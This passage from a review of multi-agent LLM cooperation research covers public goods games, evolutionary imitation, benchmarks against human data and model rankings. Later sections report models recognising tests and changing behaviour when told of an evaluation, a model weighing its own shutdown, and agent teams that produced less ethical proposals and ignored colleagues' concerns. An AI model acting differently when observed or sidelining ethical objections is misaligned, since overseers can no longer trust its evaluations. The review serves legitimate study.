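If half the population reciprocates, a reciprocator averages 1.4 and a defector 1.2. The rule multiplies the reciprocators' share by exp(0.14) and the defectors' by exp(0.12), which raises the reciprocators to 50.5%. Their advantage grows as they become more common, and eventually they take over. But if they start at 20%, below the tipping point of 25%, they average 1.04 and defectors 1.08. Their share then falls to 19.9% after one step and eventually to almost nothing.

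CoopEval's figures of 0.99 and 1.00 are therefore the outcomes from one starting mixture of models. The population improved because models that did badly under the mechanisms lost their users, not because any model learned to cooperate. Results in a marketplace whose users rarely switch models should be closer to the first column, and a marketplace that begins with mostly uncooperative agents might never reach the figures in the second.

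The example also shows why a simple average over match-ups depends on which models are included. A benchmark with one reciprocating model and one defecting model ranks the reciprocator first. If the evaluator adds three near-copies of the defector, the reciprocator makes up 20% of the population and comes last, although no agent has changed its behaviour. This is a practical concern for CoopEval, where two of the six entrants are versions of Gemini 3 Flash. Tewolde and colleagues therefore also report deviation ratings, a ranking method whose order stays the same when a copy of a model is added. The Gemini models did well on that measure too.

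Evolution can also change how models rank. In one example from the public goods game with contracts, Qwen ranked second of six models when they had equal shares, but fifth after evolution. In the averages for the same game and mechanism, Qwen fell only from first to third.

Those averages suggest why Qwen fell. It earned 1.78 at equal shares and 1.47 after evolution. The first figure is more than the 1.5 that each player gets from full cooperation, so part of that income must have come from other players. Claude averaged 0.85, less than it would have earned if everyone had defected, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes too nice under contracts. Qwen probably profited from partners like Claude and lost its advantage as they became rarer.

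### Hundreds of agents

Willis and colleagues tested much larger groups by having Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies as code. Half of the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for a collective one, with four synonyms for each attitude so that the results wouldn't depend on one word. Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games (public goods, collective risk and common pool), for a total of 9,216. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and agents saw only how many others had cooperated.

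In the first experiment, the researchers filled groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 with one model's strategies, in proportions ranging from all selfish to all collective, and drew 200 groups for each mixture. In the public goods game, Gemini's groups did fairly well even when every strategy was selfish, while Claude's and GPT's collapsed once the collective share fell to around 40%. In the common pool game, Gemini did well with any mixture in groups of four, but 64 Gemini agents achieved only half of the possible welfare even when all their strategies were collective, a failure that a developer testing only groups of four would have missed.

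The second experiment simulated 512 users who could change both their model and the attitude they asked for. Each generation had four steps:

1. The program sorts users into groups, of either 4 or 64, until everyone has played in four games.
2. Each user compares payoffs with one random peer and may copy that peer's model and attitude.
3. Each user's model and attitude each have a 0.25% chance of changing at random.
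4. Anyone whose model or attitude has changed draws a new strategy from the matching set.

The chance of copying is

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (*peer's payoff* − *own payoff*)))

with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1 and β, the strength of selection, set to 1. A user who earned 0.5 copies a peer who earned 0.6 with a probability of 52.5%, and even the largest possible gap raises this only to 73%. Users therefore often copy someone who did worse, but small advantages add up over 2,000 generations. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. The model columns show the percentage of users with each model, adding both attitudes together.

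| Game | Group size | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Collective attitude | Welfare efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 37 | 44 | 18 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 9 | 18 | 73 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 37 | 17 | 47 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 6 | 7 | 87 | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 4 | 8 | 84 | 8 | 56% | 91% |
| Common pool | 64 | 47 | 19 | 35 | 19% | 15% |

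Selfish strategies dominated every game in groups of 64 agents, and welfare was low. Willis and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom when many agents interact and users copy whoever earns more.

In the public goods game, welfare was 65% in groups of four and 4% in groups of 64. The multiplier stayed at 2, so a contributor's return on each unit fell from 0.5 to about 0.03 as the group grew, and the result doesn't separate the effect of group size from the effect of this lower return. The experiment is still useful in practice because it shows what happens when more users share a good whose multiplier stays the same.

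Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups partly to selection between groups. When groups are formed at random, some groups of four will contain only collective agents, and their high payoffs lead others to imitate them. A group of 64 will almost never contain only collective agents. But a robustness check gives this explanation little support. When each user played 16 games per generation instead of four, lucky groupings should have mattered less, yet public goods welfare in groups of four fell only from 65% to 63%.

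Conditional strategies may be a better explanation. Many of the agents cooperate if enough others did so in the previous round. In a group of four, each agent is one of only three that any other agent sees, so one agent's contribution can keep the rest contributing. In a group of 64, each agent is one of 63, so one contribution has almost no effect.

### Group size is not population size

Huynh and colleagues also simulated imitation, but found that a larger population could favour cooperation. They varied the population size and kept every group at six agents. When the population was a single group, imitation favoured the model that contributed least. In a population of 30 that formed random groups, it favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share, provided the risk of disaster was moderate or high.

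Within one group, whoever contributes less always earns more. Suppose six agents start with 40 units each and have a 90% chance of losing whatever they keep if the group misses its target. If five contribute 20 units each and the sixth contributes 18, the group misses the target by 2 units. The five can expect to keep 2.0 units each and the sixth 2.2, so the agent that caused the failure looks the most successful. In a larger population, agents can also compare themselves with members of groups that reached the target, who kept 20 units each.

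Willis and colleagues kept the population at 512 and varied the group size, so the two results don't conflict. Reporting only that "more agents" raised or lowered cooperation leaves out whether the group size or the population changed.

The strength of imitation also differs between the studies, although both set β to 1, because the effect of β depends on the payoff scale. Huynh and colleagues measure payoffs in units of the game, so an advantage of 5 units makes copying 99% likely. Evaluators should therefore report copying probabilities for typical payoff gaps.

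### Strategies written as code

Writing strategies as code makes large groups practical and the strategies easy to inspect. Willis and colleagues ran every strategy through all 5,461 possible histories of three opponents' moves in a seven-round game.

Sometimes reading the code is enough to predict how a group will behave. The most typical of GPT's selfish public goods strategies contributes nothing in the first round or after any round in which fewer than half of the others contributed, and it stops contributing for good after two such rounds in a row. A group of its copies will therefore never contribute anything. This is consistent with the simulations, in which groups made up mostly of GPT's selfish strategies had close to the lowest possible welfare.

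However, coded agents can't talk or revise their strategy during play. A model that plays round by round might change its strategy if its group is failing, or another agent might talk it into a bad deal.

How serious these losses are depends on the deployment. Willis and colleagues have in mind assistants that act too often for users to approve each request and that have no channel for negotiation. A fixed policy is a reasonable model of such an agent, but not of one that bargains over a contract. Researchers could test how well the coded strategies stand in for the models by having the same models play round by round in groups of four and comparing how much each cooperates.

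### Unfamiliar partners

The designs so far mostly test models with other entrants on the same list. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that tested agents with partners and situations their designers hadn't seen. Concordia is a text-based simulator in which a language model acts as game master and decides what follows from each agent's actions. The contest adapted Melting Pot's approach of placing agents among background players.

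Twenty-five teams each submitted the software around an agent, and all agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B. The scenarios involved haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, deciding whether to join a strike, negotiating an alliance between two villages, and playing small games on a reality show. Copies of the submitted agent outnumbered the background players in "resident" scenarios and were outnumbered by them in "visitor" scenarios. An agent that enforces good behaviour among its copies may do well as a resident, while a visitor has to recognise and adapt to what the others already do.

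Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers evaluated their agents on 14 held-out ones. The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five submissions did clearly better than a simple baseline agent. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher during practice, which suggests they had tuned the agents to the public scenarios. Agents did particularly badly when a scenario required persuasion or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The low scores are weak evidence about current models because the contest used a single small model from 2024.

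The ranking also changed with the population in the contest's final, where the top five agents and the baseline played one another. The leader from the first phase came last, behind the baseline, and the agent that had been fourth won. Part of this may be noise, because the first-phase ratings of the top five were so close that the leader had only about a 54% chance of beating the fifth. But the gap was wider in the final, where the winner's rating implied a 68% chance of beating the last-placed agent. Several other ranking methods also put the same three agents on top in the final, in the same order.

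### What a ranking of models means

A model's score in a social dilemma, unlike its score on a mathematics exam, can depend on which other models take part, because it may cooperate with them, exploit them or lose to them. Group size can also matter. In Willis and colleagues' public goods game, GPT-5.4 Mini was the least popular model in groups of four and by far the most popular in groups of 64, so neither result can be treated as its true rank.

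Sometimes one agent earns more than another against every possible partner. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, for example, a defector always earns more than a cooperator would in its place, so it ranks higher in any population. But a population made up only of defectors earns the least. So a ranking that holds in every population can still be a poor guide to which model is best for the group.

| Population tested | What the evaluator can say | What could change the result |
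|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | How a fleet running on that model performs at the tested group size | One agent from another company |
| A fixed mixture | How each model does against this mixture | Different shares, a new model or a near-copy of an old one |
| Unfamiliar partners | How an agent copes with partners its designers didn't prepare for | Partners unlike the ones tested |
| Users who imitate success | Which models and instructions spread from this starting mixture under this copying rule | A different start, group size or population size, or users who rarely switch |

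An evaluator can make a ranking more useful by publishing the payoff of every model in every match-up. Readers can then weight the payoffs by how common they expect each model to be in their own market, and calculate a new ranking without running more games. This works well for pairs, since six models form only 21 different pairs, including each model with its own copy. But there are 462 ways to fill a group of six from six models, and more than 11 million ways to fill a group of 64. For large groups, the evaluator has to pick a few plausible mixtures to test. Adding a single outsider to a group of copies is a good place to start, because it can make a group that just reaches its target fall short.

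## What simulated results show about people and deployed agents

A simulation that closely matches human behaviour may be useful to a social scientist, but it wouldn't reassure a company about its AI assistants, because people often let public goods fail.

### Agents as stand-ins for people

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, make the optimistic case. They think simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false alarm. Wider use depends on solving five problems, which they consider tractable:

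- *diversity*: the answers vary less than people's do;
- *bias*: the model misrepresents particular groups;
- *sycophancy*: the model gives answers that please the user;
- *alienness*: the answers look human but come from a non-human process;
- *generalization*: accuracy drops in unfamiliar settings.

The best evidence for simulating people with LLMs comes from a test on 70 preregistered experiments with representative American samples. GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the experiments' effects, after adjustment for measurement error. In another study, researchers interviewed 1,052 people and gave each transcript to an agent. The agents matched those people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Both tests mainly involved individuals answering questions, so they don't show whether errors would build up as agents react to each other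 over many rounds.

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) take a more restrictive view in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*. They argue that a language model tends to act as an "average persona", giving typical responses and leaving out unusual ones. This matters because groups with the same average can behave very differently. Suppose each of 100 people will join a protest once a certain number of others have joined. If the first person needs no others, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to 99, everyone joins. If each person needs about 50 others, which is the average in the first case, nobody joins.

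Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies. Most compared their results with real data, but fewer than half checked how much the agents varied, and most of those that did found less variation than among people. Wu and colleagues say that when variation is too low, researchers should claim only qualitative, group-level patterns.

Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, set different limits on LLM agents for different uses. They favour them for serious games (games for training or discussion) and accept them for exploration if the pattern holds with new seeds, reworded prompts and a different model. For causal explanations, they want the language model confined to a small part of a conventional simulation with explicit rules, and proof that it adds something a simpler rule doesn't. They consider precise forecasts, such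 as election results, unsupported.

Both sides therefore accept exploratory use but disagree about how far the method can go beyond it. Anthis and colleagues expect richer prompts, training on social science data and better models to overcome much of the problem, while Taillandier and colleagues think it is still unclear whether the limits are inherent in models that predict the next word.

### A benchmark with human data

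In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested interacting agents directly with SILICA, a benchmark of five environments that have published human results. He tested 12 open-weight models, all small enough for one consumer graphics card, in 9,115 runs. For contributions and offers, a model counted as matching humans only if the whole 90% confidence interval lay within a margin fixed in advance, such as 10 percentage points either side of the human contribution.

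| Environment | Human result | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, ten rounds | Cooperation in 20–50% of rounds | 0 of 12 |
| Public goods, round one | 50% of the endowment | 8 of 11 |
| Public goods, round ten | 15% of the endowment | 0 of 11 |
| Bargaining: ultimatum offer | 40% of the money | 1 of 12 |
| Bargaining: dictator gift | 28% of the money | 0 of 12 |
| 11–20 game | A full distribution, with 17 the most common choice | No pass mark; Qwen3-32B came closest |
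| Naming game, 24 agents | A shared name always emerges | 10 of 12, in most runs |
| Naming game with a committed minority | 21–25% of the group can overturn the name | 0 of 7 |

In the ultimatum game, one agent proposes a split and the other accepts it or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. In the dictator game, the recipient cannot reject the split. In the 11–20 game, each agent receives the number it asks for, plus 20 if that number is exactly one below the other agent's. In the naming game, agents meet in random pairs and try to say the same name.

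The models matched people best at the start of an interaction. Human contributions to a public good usually fall over the rounds, but seven of the eleven models ended up contributing more than in round one, three contributed the same and one contributed less. Contributions from a simple program that gives more when others give more fell from 48% of the endowment to 7%, which is much closer to the human pattern. A language model that does worse than such a program would fail Taillandier and colleagues' test for explanatory research.

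Some first-round matches may also be superficial. Qwen3-14B's groups contributed exactly half in the first and last rounds of every run, which looks more like a default answer than a decision about the game. Qwen2.5-7B contributed exactly 40%, at the edge of the margin for a match.

Adding punishment usually raises human contributions, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models Bin Tareaf could compare. This is good evidence that punishment can backfire among these agents, but weaker evidence that it can't help them, because four of the models with public goods results already gave at least 97% of their endowment by the last round without punishment.

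Bin Tareaf concludes that these societies support only exploratory claims. The models are small and several are old, so frontier models might do better. The human results come mostly from university participants in Europe, North America and Israel, so a model that fails to reproduce them might still resemble people elsewhere.

### The same average from different behaviour

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* compares LLM agents with people as individuals as well as in groups. Its prisoner's dilemma uses the human experiment's two networks, a regular lattice with 625 positions and a network with 604 in which players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. The researchers tried nine open-weight models and used a version of Llama 4 for the main analysis because its average cooperation was closest to the human data. The averages therefore match partly because of how the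 model was chosen. The mismatch between individual agents and people is stronger evidence, because it played no part in that choice.

Groups of Llama agents reproduced the early fall in cooperation and the later levelling off. On the lattice, however, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 0.07 for the agents and 0.17 for people. On the other network, a set of identical biased coins came closer to the human distribution than the agents did, although the researchers gave the coins an advantage by setting their bias to the human average.

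The agents also responded to their neighbours differently from people. On the lattice, their response after a defection went in the opposite direction from people's. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players brought some results closer to the human data but didn't correct how the remaining agents responded.

The average contribution in a public goods game can't identify the agents' decision rule. For example, in one group of four, each agent always gives 10 tokens. In another, each agent starts at 10 and then gives whatever the other three gave on average in the previous round. Every agent in both groups gives 10 tokens in every round, so even the full distribution of contributions is identical. But the groups react differently if a free-rider replaces one member.

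| Average contribution of the other three | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that always give 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Agents that match the others | 10 | 6.7 | 2.0 | 0.3 |

A researcher who compared only the undisturbed groups with human data could badly mispredict how a free-rider would affect a human group. Changing the situation and checking whether agents and people respond alike is therefore a much better test than comparing their averages.

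Bin Tareaf found this problem in his own experiment. At first, every agent saw the same names in the same order. With six models, the agents settled on a shared name as early as his measure could detect, apparently without negotiating. In the five cases with full records, they had all picked the first name on the list. When he shuffled the list for each agent, the agents in those five cases still agreed, but took 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50.

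### What the environments leave out

A company's main concern is whether agents will behave in deployment as they do in the simulation. In the translation example, a simulated assistant can only send five or ten requests. A deployed one might also have tools to store old translations, open a second account, or email the operator to propose a quota.

The assistant's behavior also depends on its principal. A user might tell it to finish by noon whatever happens, or notice the overload and tell it to wait. Huynh and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to contribute their share unless instructed otherwise, and a company's instructions to put its customers first could override that tendency. Finally, the operator could ban the user, other services could refuse to deal with the assistant, and a court could hold the company liable.

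These omissions don't all bias the result in the same direction. Once deployed, a group might do better because its agents can negotiate a quota, or worse because they can evade one.

The meaning of the payoffs is also uncertain. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) points out that researchers can pay human participants real money but can't pay a model, and that no one knows what a model's preferences are. An experiment with points relies on the model acting as if the points had value.

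### Teams of agents on business tasks

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams built from the same model on 12 tasks that are closer to deployment. In ten, a consultancy writes a proposal for a client, such as a regional bank that wants higher profits, whose problem is based on a real US enforcement case. In the other two, a team writes software. One program recommends news from a collection in which false stories attract more views, and the other decides which patients to treat for sepsis when treatment costs eight times as much as discharge.

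Another language model scored the proposals for business value and for adherence to Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. For the software tasks, the researchers measured results directly, such as the share of sepsis cases missed. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. Human raters who scored 74 proposals from 0 to 1 also gave teams lower ethics scores, with an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents. Single agents refused more often, but refusals explained only about 22% of the gap in the consultancy tasks.

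The gap depended on the model and the task.

| Task | Team's ethics score minus single agent's, Opus 4.1 | Same difference, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |

With the newer model, the teams' business advantage in the consultancy tasks also fell, from 0.55 to 0.06. The GPT models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores in both arrangements, and GPT-5-mini's teams had trouble sending emails in the right format.

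In the Opus 4.1 teams, agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't consider the ethics of the whole proposal, and some stopped emailing colleagues who raised concerns. This is a plausible explanation of how the teams went wrong, but it comes from reading transcripts, not from an experiment that changed how the teams divided the work.

The study is good evidence that testing a model alone can give a misleading picture of a team. It can't validate results from public goods games or trading, because the team members shared a goal and had no private payoffs to protect. The clients were also fictional, so nobody faced legal consequences.

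### Recognising a game or a test

Besides reciting the answer to a textbook game, a model may realise that someone is testing it, even if it can't name the game.

Researchers often change a game's wording to keep models from recognising it, though a model may still recognise the payoffs. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* calls the two actions green and brown, and *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) leaves out the game's name and the story about prisoners.

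Bin Tareaf therefore changed the payoffs as well. In one version of his ultimatum game, an agent that rejects an offer gets 40 points out of 100 instead of nothing, so it should reject any offer below 40. People in the ordinary game tend to reject offers below about a third of the total. An agent that accepts 33 or 37 but rejects 30 is following the human pattern instead of the payoffs.

He gave each model a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50. Only R1-Distill, the one model with reasoning training, switched from rejecting to accepting at 40. Qwen3-32B rejected 30 and accepted 33, as if it had memorised the human result. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, even 10 points when rejecting would have given it 40, so it wasn't responding to the payoffs or copying people.

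Asking models whether they recognised a game was much less informative, because their answers didn't predict how they played. Another altered game was a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating always gave the higher payoff. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected 32% of the time in the last, when defection is the textbook prediction for the ordinary game.

Perrault and Wilder tested the frontier models GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 in a fictional environment where each model instance earns credits to pay for its own computing and shuts down if it runs out. The agent chooses between packages that set the work and pay for itself and another instance.

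Without any prompting, GLM referred to a test or simulation in 19% of its responses and Fable in 4%. When the prompt stated that this was an evaluation, the figures rose to 46% and 29%. Sol mentioned a test or simulation in 4 of 400 responses across all conditions. Models that have just been told about a test often don't mention it, so silence isn't evidence that a model is unaware. GLM's higher rate may partly reflect access to its full reasoning, since the companies behind Fable and Sol provide only summaries.

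When told about the evaluation in their prompt, Sol and GLM became less cooperative and Fable began to favour copies of itself. However, the same prompt also defined success as the average number of credits a model earned over many repetitions, so the new goal may have caused the change in behaviour. A cleaner experiment would mention the evaluation without changing the goal.

Small changes in description also changed behaviour. Sol often accepted its own shutdown to give 10,000 credits to an instance described as its "continuation", but almost never to one described as its "fork", although the rest of the description was the same. Perrault and Wilder therefore doubt that results from this environment predict what current models would do elsewhere. They also warn against dismissing a model's behaviour as unreal because it is guessing what people expect, since it may make similar guesses when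 its actions have real effects.

An evaluator could test whether recognising the game affects agents' behaviour by presenting the same incentives as a named public goods game, an unnamed game with unfamiliar payoffs, and a shared quota in an ordinary office task. If agents cooperate in the games but exhaust the quota, the games are poor predictors of how they behave in office work. If they behave similarly in all three, the result is more likely to apply to deployed agents, although they might still recognise the office task as a test.

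### Predictions tested against later behaviour

The most convincing evidence that simulated results apply to people or deployed agents would be a prediction that researchers record in advance and then compare with what happens. Suppose a translation service is overloaded 40% of the time, and its operator plans to show every assistant the current load. Researchers simulate the change and predict that overload will fall to 15%, plus or minus five points. The operator then makes the change on a randomly chosen half of its regional servers. If overload falls to 17% on those servers and stays at 40% on the rest, the prediction holds. If it falls only to 33%, the predicted direction was right, but a forecast of no change would have been closer.

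The test on 70 survey experiments comes closest to supporting claims about people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of how researchers validate simulations, reports correlations of about 0.85 to 0.94 between GPT-4's predictions and the human effects. The test included unpublished studies, which makes memorisation a less likely explanation. But correlation doesn't measure scale, so predictions twice the size of every human effect would still have a correlation of 1. The experiments also measured survey answers rather than behaviour in the field.

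*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes work in which language models predicted the results of economic field experiments, but were weaker on subjects such as gender, ethnicity and social norms. This is closer to real behaviour, but forecasting an experiment's result is a different task from simulating the people in it. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) introduces HUMANSTUDY-BENCH, which turns published human studies into tests that can be run on any new agent. This makes comparisons easy and repeatable, but a model may have been trained on the studies.

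Kumar and colleagues found that behaviour in small games predicts the quality of teams' scientific reports, which is one of the closest links between simulated results and deployed agents. However, the reports came from another simulation with artificial data, and the researchers found the association after collecting both sets of results.

Researchers can already fix their analysis in advance. Bin Tareaf published his plan, human benchmarks and code about three hours before his first run, and *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) is about this practice. These studies lack a comparison with later field behaviour. Project Deal, the week in which Claude agents traded people's belongings, would have been a good opportunity to make one. Researchers could have simulated the market beforehand, recorded the predicted number of deals and prices, and checked them against the results.
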